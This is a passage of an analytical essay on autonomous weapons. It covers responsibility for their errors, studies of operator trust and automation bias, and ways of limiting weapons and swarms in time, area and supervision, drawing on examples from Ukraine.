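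They consider a proposal that existing NATO targeting procedures would keep commanders in control, but reply that a duty to assess a weapon doesn't give a commander the ability to assess it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to weigh, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained.

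One could reply that the commander in this example is to blame after all, for launching a weapon without understanding it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give some support to this view. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they chose to rely on something random. If the commander knew that nobody had tried the munition over stony ground and launched it anyway, taking that chance was itself a fault.

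This reply closes much of the gap, but how convincing it is depends on why the commander didn't understand the munition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who must check an aircraft's systems before relying on them but can't avoid trusting engineers and inspectors too. They add that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If the manual contained a false claim that the munition worked on any terrain, the blame would shift towards whoever wrote or approved the manual. If the army had cut the training course to three days, some of the blame would fall on whoever made that decision. Several people may then share the blame, rather than nobody being to blame.

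Blame for recklessness differs from blame for deliberately killing civilians, and it may not support a conviction for a serious war crime. Santoni de Sio and a co-author (2021) divided the responsibility gap into four kinds, only one of which concerns culpability.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. This would give the victims' families someone who must answer for the deaths. But a general can accept the blame without knowing anything about the munition, and punishing the general for a flaw that nobody could have found might be as unfair as Sparrow feared. The arrangement would work better if the general could refuse to sign. The general would then have both a reason and the power to ask first what terrain the munition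 was tested over.

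## When an operator's trust matches what the weapon can do

Knowing a weapon's weaknesses is useful only if it changes how people use the weapon. The munition's operator may have learned in training that the model confuses diggers with tanks, yet let a dive continue because the last thirty all hit tanks. Psychologists explain such lapses largely by the operator's trust in the machine. They studied people's trust in autopilots, factory controls and ship navigation systems long before anyone applied the idea to autonomous weapons.

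### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose if the agent fails. Reliance is an act, such as leaving the ship's gun in automatic mode. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a crew may trust the automatic mode but have no time to switch it on. Operators may also rely on automation without trusting it. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports that they tend to do this when they have too much to do. Someone who sees the gun in automatic mode therefore can't tell whether its crew trusts it.

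People can rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use the established terms "misuse" for relying too much and "disuse" for relying too little.

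Trust is calibrated if it matches what the machine can do. But trust can be right on average and still be too coarse, so Lee and See add two measures. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the munition's model finds 95 per cent of tanks in clear air but only 60 per cent in dust, an operator whose trust hardly drops in dust has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or mode instead of to the whole machine. A gun crew might rightly trust the radar to detect anything fast that approaches the ship, but not to tell a missile from a friendly jet.

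Lee and See say that trust guides people when a machine is too complex for them to understand completely. That trust can rest on what the machine has done, how it works, or what its designers built it for. The designers' purpose is easy to overlook. The Patriot crews of 2003 might have trusted their automatic mode less if they had known that its logic came from a defence against nuclear missiles.

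Trust also changes with experience, and not always in proportion to the evidence. According to Hobbs and colleagues, people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes an error. One pilot in a study they cite thought a single mistake would probably make pilots turn a system off. Crews could therefore trust a new munition too much in the first week and too little in the second, although the munition had not changed.

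### A hundred recommendations

Suppose software identifies 100 vehicles as legitimate targets and is right about 80 of them. An operator accepts or rejects each identification, and rejecting a wrong one counts as a correct decision.

| What the operator does | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 80 | 0 | 80 |
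| Accepts a random 80 per cent | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Refuses the ones that look doubtful | 72 | 15 | 87 |

The operator who accepts a random 80 per cent seems perfectly calibrated, because the rate of acceptance equals the software's reliability. Yet this operator does worse than one who never thinks about the recommendations at all. If *a* is the share that an operator accepts at random, the number of correct decisions is:

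80*a* + 20(1 − *a*) = 20 + 60*a*

Every random refusal therefore lowers the expected score. The selective operator accepts 77 recommendations, nearly as many as the random operator, but makes 19 more correct decisions by refusing different ones.

An operator who refuses some recommendations does better than one who accepts them all only if they refuse more wrong recommendations than right ones. The selective operator refuses 15 wrong ones and 8 right ones. Improving on the software gets harder as the software gets better. If it were right 98 times in 100, an operator who refused both wrong recommendations would lose the whole benefit by also refusing two right ones.

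So far the example has counted all mistakes equally. Suppose instead that attacking a civilian vehicle is ten times as bad as missing a military one, so each wrongful attack adds 10 points and each missed target adds 1. Accepting everything leads to 20 wrongful attacks, or 200 points. The selective operator makes 5 wrongful attacks and misses 8 targets, for 58 points. Refusing everything misses 80 targets, for 80 points, so ignoring this software is better than always obeying it, even though it is right four times in five. The figure of ten is arbitrary, and the law doesn't specify how many missed targets are as bad as one wrongful attack. But the right amount of reliance clearly depends on the consequences of errors as well as their frequency.

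To reject only the bad recommendations, the operator needs some way to tell them from the good ones. Knowing that the software mistakes diggers for tanks when the diggers' arms are folded might provide one. The overall figure of 80 per cent can't, and neither can a general lecture on neural networks.

### Trusting equipment and trusting people

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, doubt that soldiers can trust autonomous weapons in the way war requires. They distinguish trust based on expecting something to behave reliably from trust based on knowing another's values, beliefs and dispositions. A soldier needs only the first kind for a rifle. But no plan covers everything in a battle, so soldiers also have to predict what their comrades will do in situations nobody has trained for, based on what those comrades care about.

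They argue that a weapon worth calling autonomous adapts its behaviour, so it won't be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war for soldiers to trust it as they trust a rifle. Soldiers would need the deeper kind of trust, but the way armed forces now buy weapons, train with them and send them to war gives soldiers no chance to develop it. In the slides for their talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they add that such a machine may have nothing like human beliefs or desires for a soldier to know. They call the result paradoxical, because giving a weapon more autonomy leads soldiers to trust it less.

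The slides show that Roff and Danks mean machines that respond to changes in context and make their own plans, which they thought were probably still to come. The munition does neither, but much the same difficulty arises on the stony plains, because its test record is a poor guide there and it has no values from which anyone could predict its behaviour.

The slides describe the "why" of ordinary equipment as purely mechanistic. For weapons like the gun and the munition, knowing what the mechanism responds to can partly fill the role that Roff and Danks give to knowledge of values, so a commander might still have some basis for trust. Such knowledge could help much less with a machine that makes plans. Interviewed in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who gives the order doesn't know how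 the robot will move through the room, or even what it will consider hostile.

Roff and Danks suggest three remedies and think that armies may need all of them:

- a specialist handler for each system, like the handler of a military dog;
- training in which the whole unit works with the system, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions;
- a new way of developing and buying weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

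These would probably help, but they may not produce the deeper kind of trust. Wood also recommends the familiarity that a handler gains, but this is a more detailed form of trust in the system's reliability and needn't involve any knowledge of values.

A paper from RUSI, a British defence institute, sets a lower standard. It holds that people can trust AI if they have certain expectations of its behaviour, without reference to intentions or morality. It adds that reliable technology isn't enough to produce appropriate trust, and that armed forces also have to change their training, culture and command structures. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles, treats trust in autonomous weapons as binary, depending on whether people see the weapons as tools, which need only be reliable and predictable, or as moral agents, which must meet a higher standard. This leaves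 out most of what a commander has to decide, because a commander who is sure a weapon is a tool still has to judge how far to trust it in particular terrain and weather.

### Errors in both directions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

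In their comparison of Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues warn that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into crucial and even obvious errors. Reliable machines may make this bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Decades of good service are the best reason for the crew of the ship's gun to trust it, but they also give the crew little practice in catching its mistakes.

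The same study gives the USS Vincennes as an example of aversion, but if the display was as hard to read as Ding's account suggests, the crew may have misread the correct data rather than distrusted them. Researchers often can't tell from a record of what people did whether those people trusted the machine, so they have turned to experiments.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments on a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each. Four were marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant chose again and then decided whether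 to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

The robot described itself as fallible, but its opinions were worthless because the researchers had programmed it to agree or disagree at random, half the time each. The researchers didn't tell the participants this, or whether any of their answers were right.

In the first experiment, 135 people worked in a laboratory with a humanoid robot that was either physically present or projected on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. They were right in 72.1 per cent of trials before hearing its opinion, but in only 53.8 per cent after a disagreement. In the second, 423 people worked online with one of three virtual robots. They reversed 67.3 per cent of identifications after a disagreement, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.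 The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9 per cent of the time with the most humanlike version and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

The drop in accuracy applies only to trials where the robot disagreed. People almost never changed their answer when it agreed, so accuracy across all trials fell by roughly half as much, which is still a serious loss from advice that contained no information.

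It is less clear that the participants were unreasonable. On average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers. If two observers disagree about a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the better observer is more likely to be right, so it makes sense to defer to a partner who is better at the task. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was in that rating, and nothing in the task could have corrected it. The experiments therefore show how readily people trust a machine whose performance they have never seen, but not whether they keep trusting it after watching it fail.

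Holbrook and colleagues say they intended the task only to make people feel that the stakes were grave, not to model real targeting. A military analyst would usually have more to check the advice against than a fading memory of a symbol. But soldiers often have to decide before they can learn whether their last decision was right, and the experiments reproduce that part of the problem well.

### Does knowing about AI help?

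Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI use its advice differently. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of the tail. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

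Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI from questions about their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after the algorithm gave its opinion. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a modest background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest scores. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

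These percentages include cases where the algorithm supported the person's first answer. A random opinion on a yes-or-no question will contradict the first answer half the time, so if people rarely changed an answer that the algorithm supported, they changed their answer in roughly 40, 50 and 32 per cent of disagreements. These rates are closer to those in the drone experiments than the published figures are.

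The curve measures how often people changed their minds, whether or not they were right to. Half the advice was correct, and the participants needed help. In practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. There were also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The researchers couldn't randomly assign people a background in AI, so something else about the well-informed participants might explain their caution.

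### Cadets and serving soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where careful viewers could check the answer, the cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent. The civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent.

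Many of those trials involved correct advice, which gave nobody a chance to make this error. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of an adviser's quality, switching nearly twice as often for one with extensive testing and training as for one still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

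Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. The difference could also have other causes. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians, and people who can do a task have less reason to defer to advice. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots had become familiar. General background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the statistical model took account of who was a cadet. If that result holds, skill at the task may matter more than knowing about AI, though the model used only 870 trials and could have missed a modest effect.

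The study also reports aversion to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. The trial counts imply that this figure includes trials in which people already had the right answer and kept it, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

The cadets were not yet operators, and they had volunteered for a small amount of course credit. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Studies of serving personnel have mostly measured attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and a co-author in which some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how armed forces should use and oversee it. These surveys can't replace experiments with trained crews at their own consoles, because a soldier can give cautious answers in a questionnaire and still press the button when a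 screen displays "missile".

### Displays that give reasons

Some researchers have studied a more practical question, whether a better display can help operators decide when to refuse advice. In several studies, participants managed unmanned vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. For each mission, software called the Recommender proposed its top-ranked vehicle as Plan A and an alternative as Plan B. To check the proposal, participants had to weigh conditions in the area, the vehicles' capabilities (such as fuel consumption) and how much each capability mattered for the mission.

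In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the advisory software, called the Recommender, was right 75 per cent of the time, so a participant who always accepted its advice would have scored 75 per cent. Every participant used both a basic display, which showed how much importance the Recommender gave to each capability, and a fuller one, which also showed how it had made its calculations. Only some participants also saw how confident the Recommender was. The fuller display made people more accurate in deciding when to accept the advice, but the confidence information did not.

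*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), a follow-up that tested 73 students on 150 missions each, puts the effect of fuller displays in the team's earlier studies at *d* = 0.43. This means the average gain was 0.43 times the standard deviation (the spread) of individual gains. If those gains follow a bell curve, about two people in three do better with the fuller display, and the rest do the same or worse. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* left out the basic display because it had consistently produced poor results.

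The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes studies in which more transparent displays led people both to accept more correct proposals and to reject more incorrect ones. A display that only made people more trusting would lead them to accept more correct proposals but reject fewer incorrect ones. Improvement in both distinguishes the selective operator from the other two in the 100-recommendation example.

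Explanations can also have the opposite effect. Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school entrance questions with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), showed people a model that estimated the prices of New York flats. People who saw its inner workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who saw only its estimates, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

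The literature that Kahn and colleagues draw on also indicates that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encourage people to check the output independently.

That may explain why the vehicle displays succeeded where other explanations failed. A participant who saw that the Recommender had misjudged the effect of the wind could check this against the map and choose Plan B. An explanation that highlights the words supporting an answer gives the user an argument for the answer but no independent way to test it. A heat map over a turret might likewise seem to the munition's operator like a reason to trust the score. A note that the model has seen few images of stony ground would help the operator see why the score could be wrong.

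### Trust placed before launch

In all these experiments, a person received advice and then made the decision. The results therefore apply most directly to operators who approve each strike, and less directly to users of an autonomous weapon, who get no recommendation to accept or refuse.

The aircraft-identification experiments apply less directly to a supervisor who can stop an attack. If the ship's gun picks the wrong target, it will fire unless someone intervenes, so the supervisor's typical error is to do nothing. The experiments measured only how often people changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and Kahn and colleagues say that their design couldn't capture failures to act. Participants had seven or ten seconds, which is close to what a gun crew gets, but the crew would also have to notice a problem without anyone asking them a question.

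The munition's commander has to place nearly all their trust in it before launch. Danks likewise says in the interview with Increment that people need a real chance to say yes or no before the mission starts, because they may be unable to recall the weapon afterwards. He also thinks designers are good at making systems that work reliably in particular contexts, but that the systems are not necessarily good at recognising which context they are in. If so, the commander has to identify the context.

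This makes the commander's trust much coarser than that of someone who judges each recommendation. Suppose the munition would make 100 attacks, 80 of them on the right targets. Of the 60 attacks over farmland, 57 would be right and 3 wrong. Of the 40 over the plains, 23 would be right and 17 wrong. A commander who knows only the overall figure can launch everywhere or nowhere. Knowing the results for each region would let the commander stay off the plains, which would prevent 17 wrongful attacks but give up 23 good ones.

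Suppose the commander also learns that the model misclassifies diggers as tanks, and that 15 of the attacks on the plains would occur near quarries, 12 of them wrong. Keeping the munition away from the quarries would prevent those 12 attacks and give up only 3 correct ones. The commander never sees an individual target, but can still decide where to trust the munition by knowing why the model fails.

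Most commanders will have to rely on other people for such knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish trust, which comes from experience with something, from confidence, which can come from faith in the people and procedures behind it. A commander who has never flown the munition may launch it out of confidence in the army's testers. The danger is then less one person's automation bias than what the organisation tells people to believe. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who set those procedures are at fault. For example, the Army had trained the Patriot crews to trust their system. None of the experiments tested people working under such orders.

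Diplomats have paid more attention to control than to trust. McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, found that discussions about regulation almost never mentioned trusting a system to behave as desired. Automation bias has since come up in the UN talks, where a May 2025 text called for measures to detect, correct or mitigate it. For a supervised gun, those measures could include drills in which the display is wrong. They are harder to devise for a munition that flies beyond radio contact, because its commander may never find out what it hit. Participants in the drone experiments never learned whether they had been right either. If nobody inspects the wrecks, a commander can go on trusting a munition that has been destroying diggers.

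## Reducing complexity by limiting the weapon and its use

The army may have no time to find out what the munition's model responds to over the stony plains. It can still reduce the number of situations that people must foresee, although the model remains just as opaque. Each yes-or-no condition that the commander fixes in advance halves that number. Launching only in daylight, in clear air and away from towns fixes three conditions. If there are twenty conditions, fixing eight leaves 4,096 situations instead of more than a million.

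In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) sort such measures into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and human supervision. They drew partly on a 2019 workshop where experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination of measures suited every attack, but they expect most attacks to need all three kinds.

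| Measure | What becomes easier to foresee | Military cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | Whether the intended targets are lawful | No strikes on lorries or buildings the enemy has taken over | The model mistakes something else for a tank |
| Limit the time | How much the surroundings can change after launch | Less time to find a target | Recognition errors also occur within the limit |
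| Limit the area | What the weapon can meet | Targets may leave the area | The weapon loses track of its position |
| No learning in the field | Whether the weapon still behaves as it did in tests | Slower adaptation to new vehicles and decoys | The enemy changes and the model doesn't |
| Self-deactivation | When the danger ends | Lost munitions | The mechanism breaks |
| Keep civilians out | Who may be near a strike | Loss of surprise, and troops to guard the boundary | People come in anyway |
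| Live supervision | How someone will handle unplanned situations | Staff, time and a radio link | The operator is late, inattentive or cut off |

### Limits on the weapon

A time limit reduces how much the search area can change during the flight, but it does not make the model better at recognising targets. Suppose 20 diggers are in the area at launch, six more arrive every hour, and the model mistakes one digger in five for a tank. If the munition scanned every digger during a four-hour flight, it would mistake 8.8 of them for tanks on average. A forty-minute limit would lower that average to 4.8, but no time limit could lower it below 4, because 20 diggers were there at launch.

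Shorter flights may even increase errors if the weapon would have used the extra time to look again. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for longer before acting, which makes misidentification less likely. His argument doesn't apply to the munition, which dives as soon as a score passes the threshold.

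If the diggers and tanks were evenly spread, cutting the area to a quarter would leave about five diggers and a quarter of the tanks, so the share of mistaken targets would stay the same. To lower it, the commander has to choose a quarter where diggers are less likely, such as one without a quarry. Boulanin and colleagues also suggest programming in a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as schools and hospitals, but this works only for places that someone has mapped.

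Limits on a weapon's effects can give a military more options. When Deptula commanded patrols over northern Iraq, Iraqi forces placed air-defence weapons close to sites protected by the laws of war. Deptula had aircraft destroy these weapons with inert bombs, which contain no explosive. The patrols could not lawfully have attacked them with explosive bombs.

Self-deactivation needs a backup because the mechanism can fail. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, a 1996 treaty protocol allows no more than one in ten to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. It also requires a backup to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The ICRC wants a similar backup on autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise. Neither self-deactivation nor the backup affects what the weapon attacks before it switches off.

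Who sets the limits also matters. Kayser and Pletsch note that some weapons require the user to enter limits for each mission, while others offer a few ready-made modes. Entering limits takes longer, but it makes the user think about the particular attack. A crew that picks a ready-made mode may rely on assumptions made for a different war, as the Patriot crews did.

### Limits on the surroundings

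Navies and air forces can declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft to stay out. On land, soldiers can put up barriers and signs. Armies tried this with landmines, and Boulanin and colleagues judge that it failed to protect civilians. One difficulty is that a barrier has to last as long as the weapon it encloses, and a minefield may outlast the army that laid it. A time limit on the weapon makes a barrier more credible, because soldiers can guard a boundary for forty minutes.

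An attacking weapon usually searches ground that the enemy holds, where its user can't build fences or post guards. The commander can only choose a place that seems empty of civilians, and may have no way to check once the munition is in the air.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times report based on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. These sources said that operators had directed the drone towards a particular place and that it carried an autonomous targeting system. Limiting a weapon to one place gives civilians little protection if that place is a city. Better target recognition might not have saved these three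 people either, because according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments.

### Limits of live supervision

Supervision is the only measure in the table that can deal with a situation nobody planned for, because a person may recognise it when it happens. But one person can't watch the weapon, the target and the surroundings at once. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots, for the number of people needed to operate them safely:

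people = vehicles + payloads + 1

A group of munitions needs one person for each munition, one for each payload (the equipment a munition carries), and one safety officer. One munition with one payload therefore needs three people, and fifty such munitions need 101, which removes much of the reason for making them autonomous. An army can save some effort by watching a munition less closely while it flies to its search area and more closely once it is armed and looking for targets.

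The delay between an order and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. If a munition's dive lasts 15 seconds and the link delays orders by 20 seconds, the operator cannot stop the strike once the dive has begun.

Better sensors can make supervision harder. Martyshchenko's *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it", 2026), a Radio Svoboda report, quotes someone praising software that marks a target a kilometre away when the pilot may not even see it. This helps a pilot hunting for tanks, but a supervisor who can't see the object has nothing to check the mark against.

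### Building limits into the software

Developers can divide the software into modules that exchange as little information as possible. If navigation depends on ten of the twenty conditions and target recognition on the other ten, testers face 1,024 situations for each module, or 2,048 altogether, instead of 1,048,576. Developers can also trace a fault to one module and replace that module without retraining the other.

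Dividing the system into modules reduces complexity only if the modules are independent. If the navigation and recognition modules use the same camera, dust may cause the munition to lose track of its position just as its recogniser starts making mistakes. Separation can also reduce performance, because a single model trained for the whole task can use information that one module would not pass to the next.

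Another option is to constrain the learned model with simple rules that it can't override. The model may propose a target, but the munition attacks only if the object is also warm, inside the permitted area and at least 200 metres from any building on the map. Anyone can read these rules, and they apply regardless of the score the model gives.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a related design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over if a sophisticated one has problems. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller was based on that of the older 747. A munition can't copy this design completely because no simple program can recognise a tank, so the munition's fixed rules can block an attack but can't choose a better target.

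The rules also depend on accurate measurements. If the enemy broadcasts false satellite signals, the munition may calculate that it is inside its boundary when it is five kilometres outside. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that avoid this problem by using computer vision models to compare camera images of roads and rivers with stored satellite pictures. A boundary rule that looks simple would then depend on a second complex recognition system.

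An enemy can also understand simple rules. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia drone. Anyone who recovers such a drone may learn from its code what to hide and what to imitate.

Developers can also design the munition not to attack an object that looks unlike anything in its training images. It could then keep searching, or fly to an agreed place and disarm itself. If 90 of every 100 diggers and 60 of every 100 tanks on the plains look unfamiliar, this check would spare most of the diggers but also most of the tanks. The enemy could make the munition miss more tanks by covering them with odd shapes.

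Unfamiliar images are hard to detect. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those they were trained on. A munition that relied on such estimates to detect unfamiliar scenes might treat one as ordinary.

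The safe state also differs between weapons. The munition can usually refrain from attacking without endangering anyone on its own side. If the ship's gun holds fire because a missile looks unfamiliar, the missile may hit the ship. The crew therefore has to be the gun's fallback, and has only seconds to act.

### What remains uncertain about the gun and the munition

The gun, with its simple rule and short range, already operates under most of these limits. Kayser and Pletsch point out that such guns stay in one position with their users beside them. A ship moves, but the crew moves with it and knows where any shooting will take place.

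The main remaining uncertainty is whose aircraft are in the air. The crew could set the gun to fire only at faster targets, which would spare more friendly aircraft, but the gun would then also let through slow attack drones, some of which fly at less than 200 kilometres an hour. The crew therefore still needs to know which friendly aircraft are due back.

The commander could shrink the munition's search area from 100 square kilometres to a block two kilometres on each side, where a reconnaissance drone has just found a column of tanks. The munition would search for up to forty minutes, ignore anything near a known quarry, and then deactivate itself. If the drone's footage shows no civilian vehicles in the block, the model's tendency to confuse diggers with tanks matters much less.

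With these limits, the commander needs to know less about the model but more about the block. A digger may arrive after the reconnaissance drone leaves, or may have been under a roof when the drone passed. No one knows how the model will react to objects the drone missed. The limits therefore work best where the army can observe the ground well, which enemy air defences may prevent.

### Why swarms are harder to limit

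Limiting each drone does not tightly limit a swarm. If each of fifty drones may strike once, the swarm may strike fifty times. A swarm's advantage is that its drones act on one another's data, so separating them like software modules would defeat its purpose. The ICRC adds that people can describe a complex swarm's performance only in probabilities, which depend on the conditions they expect. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects.

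The ICRC proposes limiting the number of strikes and the time and area in which they can occur, and banning some swarm technologies altogether. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter smaller munitions, is a partial precedent. It doesn't ban a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each one detects and attacks a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

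A cap on strikes is difficult to enforce if the drones have to keep count together. Suppose fifty drones share a limit of ten strikes, and jamming splits them into two groups. Neither group knows how many strikes the other has made, so together they may make twenty. Developers could avoid this by arming only ten drones and using the rest as scouts. The cap would then hold without communication, but the swarm would lose strikes whenever an armed drone was in the wrong place or the enemy shot it down.

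To prevent a chain of errors, developers could stop drones from accepting weaker evidence when a neighbour has reported a tank. They could also require a second drone to confirm each target. The second drone adds little if it uses the same model and so makes the same errors. One with a different sensor would be a better check, though the swarm would have to wait for it to arrive.

### Fast enemies, jamming and Ukraine

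Strict limits cost most against an enemy that moves quickly or jams radio links. If a tank can drive at 20 kilometres an hour and the last report of its position is *t* hours old, it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of:

π × (20*t*)² square kilometres

This area is about 9 square kilometres after five minutes and about 79 after fifteen. Roads and hills may reduce it, but a commander with old information will often have to accept a large search area or give up the attack.

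Deptula argues that the side that finds and strikes targets faster has a significant advantage, and that countries that restrict themselves while Russia and China do not may invite aggression. Deptula therefore opposes bans and "excessive restrictions", but still wants armed forces to build control measures into their weapons.

Ukraine provides the best evidence of how jamming affects drones. In November 2024, The Christian Science Monitor cited a Ukrainian official who said that most units flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 per cent. An increase from 40 to 80 per cent would halve the average number of drones needed for each hit, from 2.5 to 1.25.

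The prediction was optimistic about a technology that had yet to spread, but later reports support its general direction. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot recalls hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and says the strike would have been impossible without AI guidance. The newsletter Trench Art reports that such guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to larger fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that it largely solved the jamming problem.

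These reports show that a drone which needs a continuous radio link can lose much of its value. They show less about what is lost by limiting target selection, because in many such drones the software only completes an attack that a pilot has begun. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, describes pilots flying by hand until the last stretch, and says full autonomy is hardly desirable militarily. Drones can also resist jamming without AI. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both sides had trouble bringing drones with machine learning to the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. These trail a cable that jammers can't affect, which keeps the pilot in control but limits the drone's range.

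*Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone in Ukrainian service that can pick out a target and strike it despite jamming, with or without a pilot. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that AI-guided Molniya drones might also evade conventional drone detectors. Giving up human supervision can therefore have military advantages besides resistance to jamming.

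Unforeseen behaviour also has military disadvantages. Video from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 munition lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly against moving targets. Striking rubble wastes a munition and may reveal that an attack is under way. If a weapon strikes its own side, commanders may restrict it anyway, as they did with Patriot in 2003.

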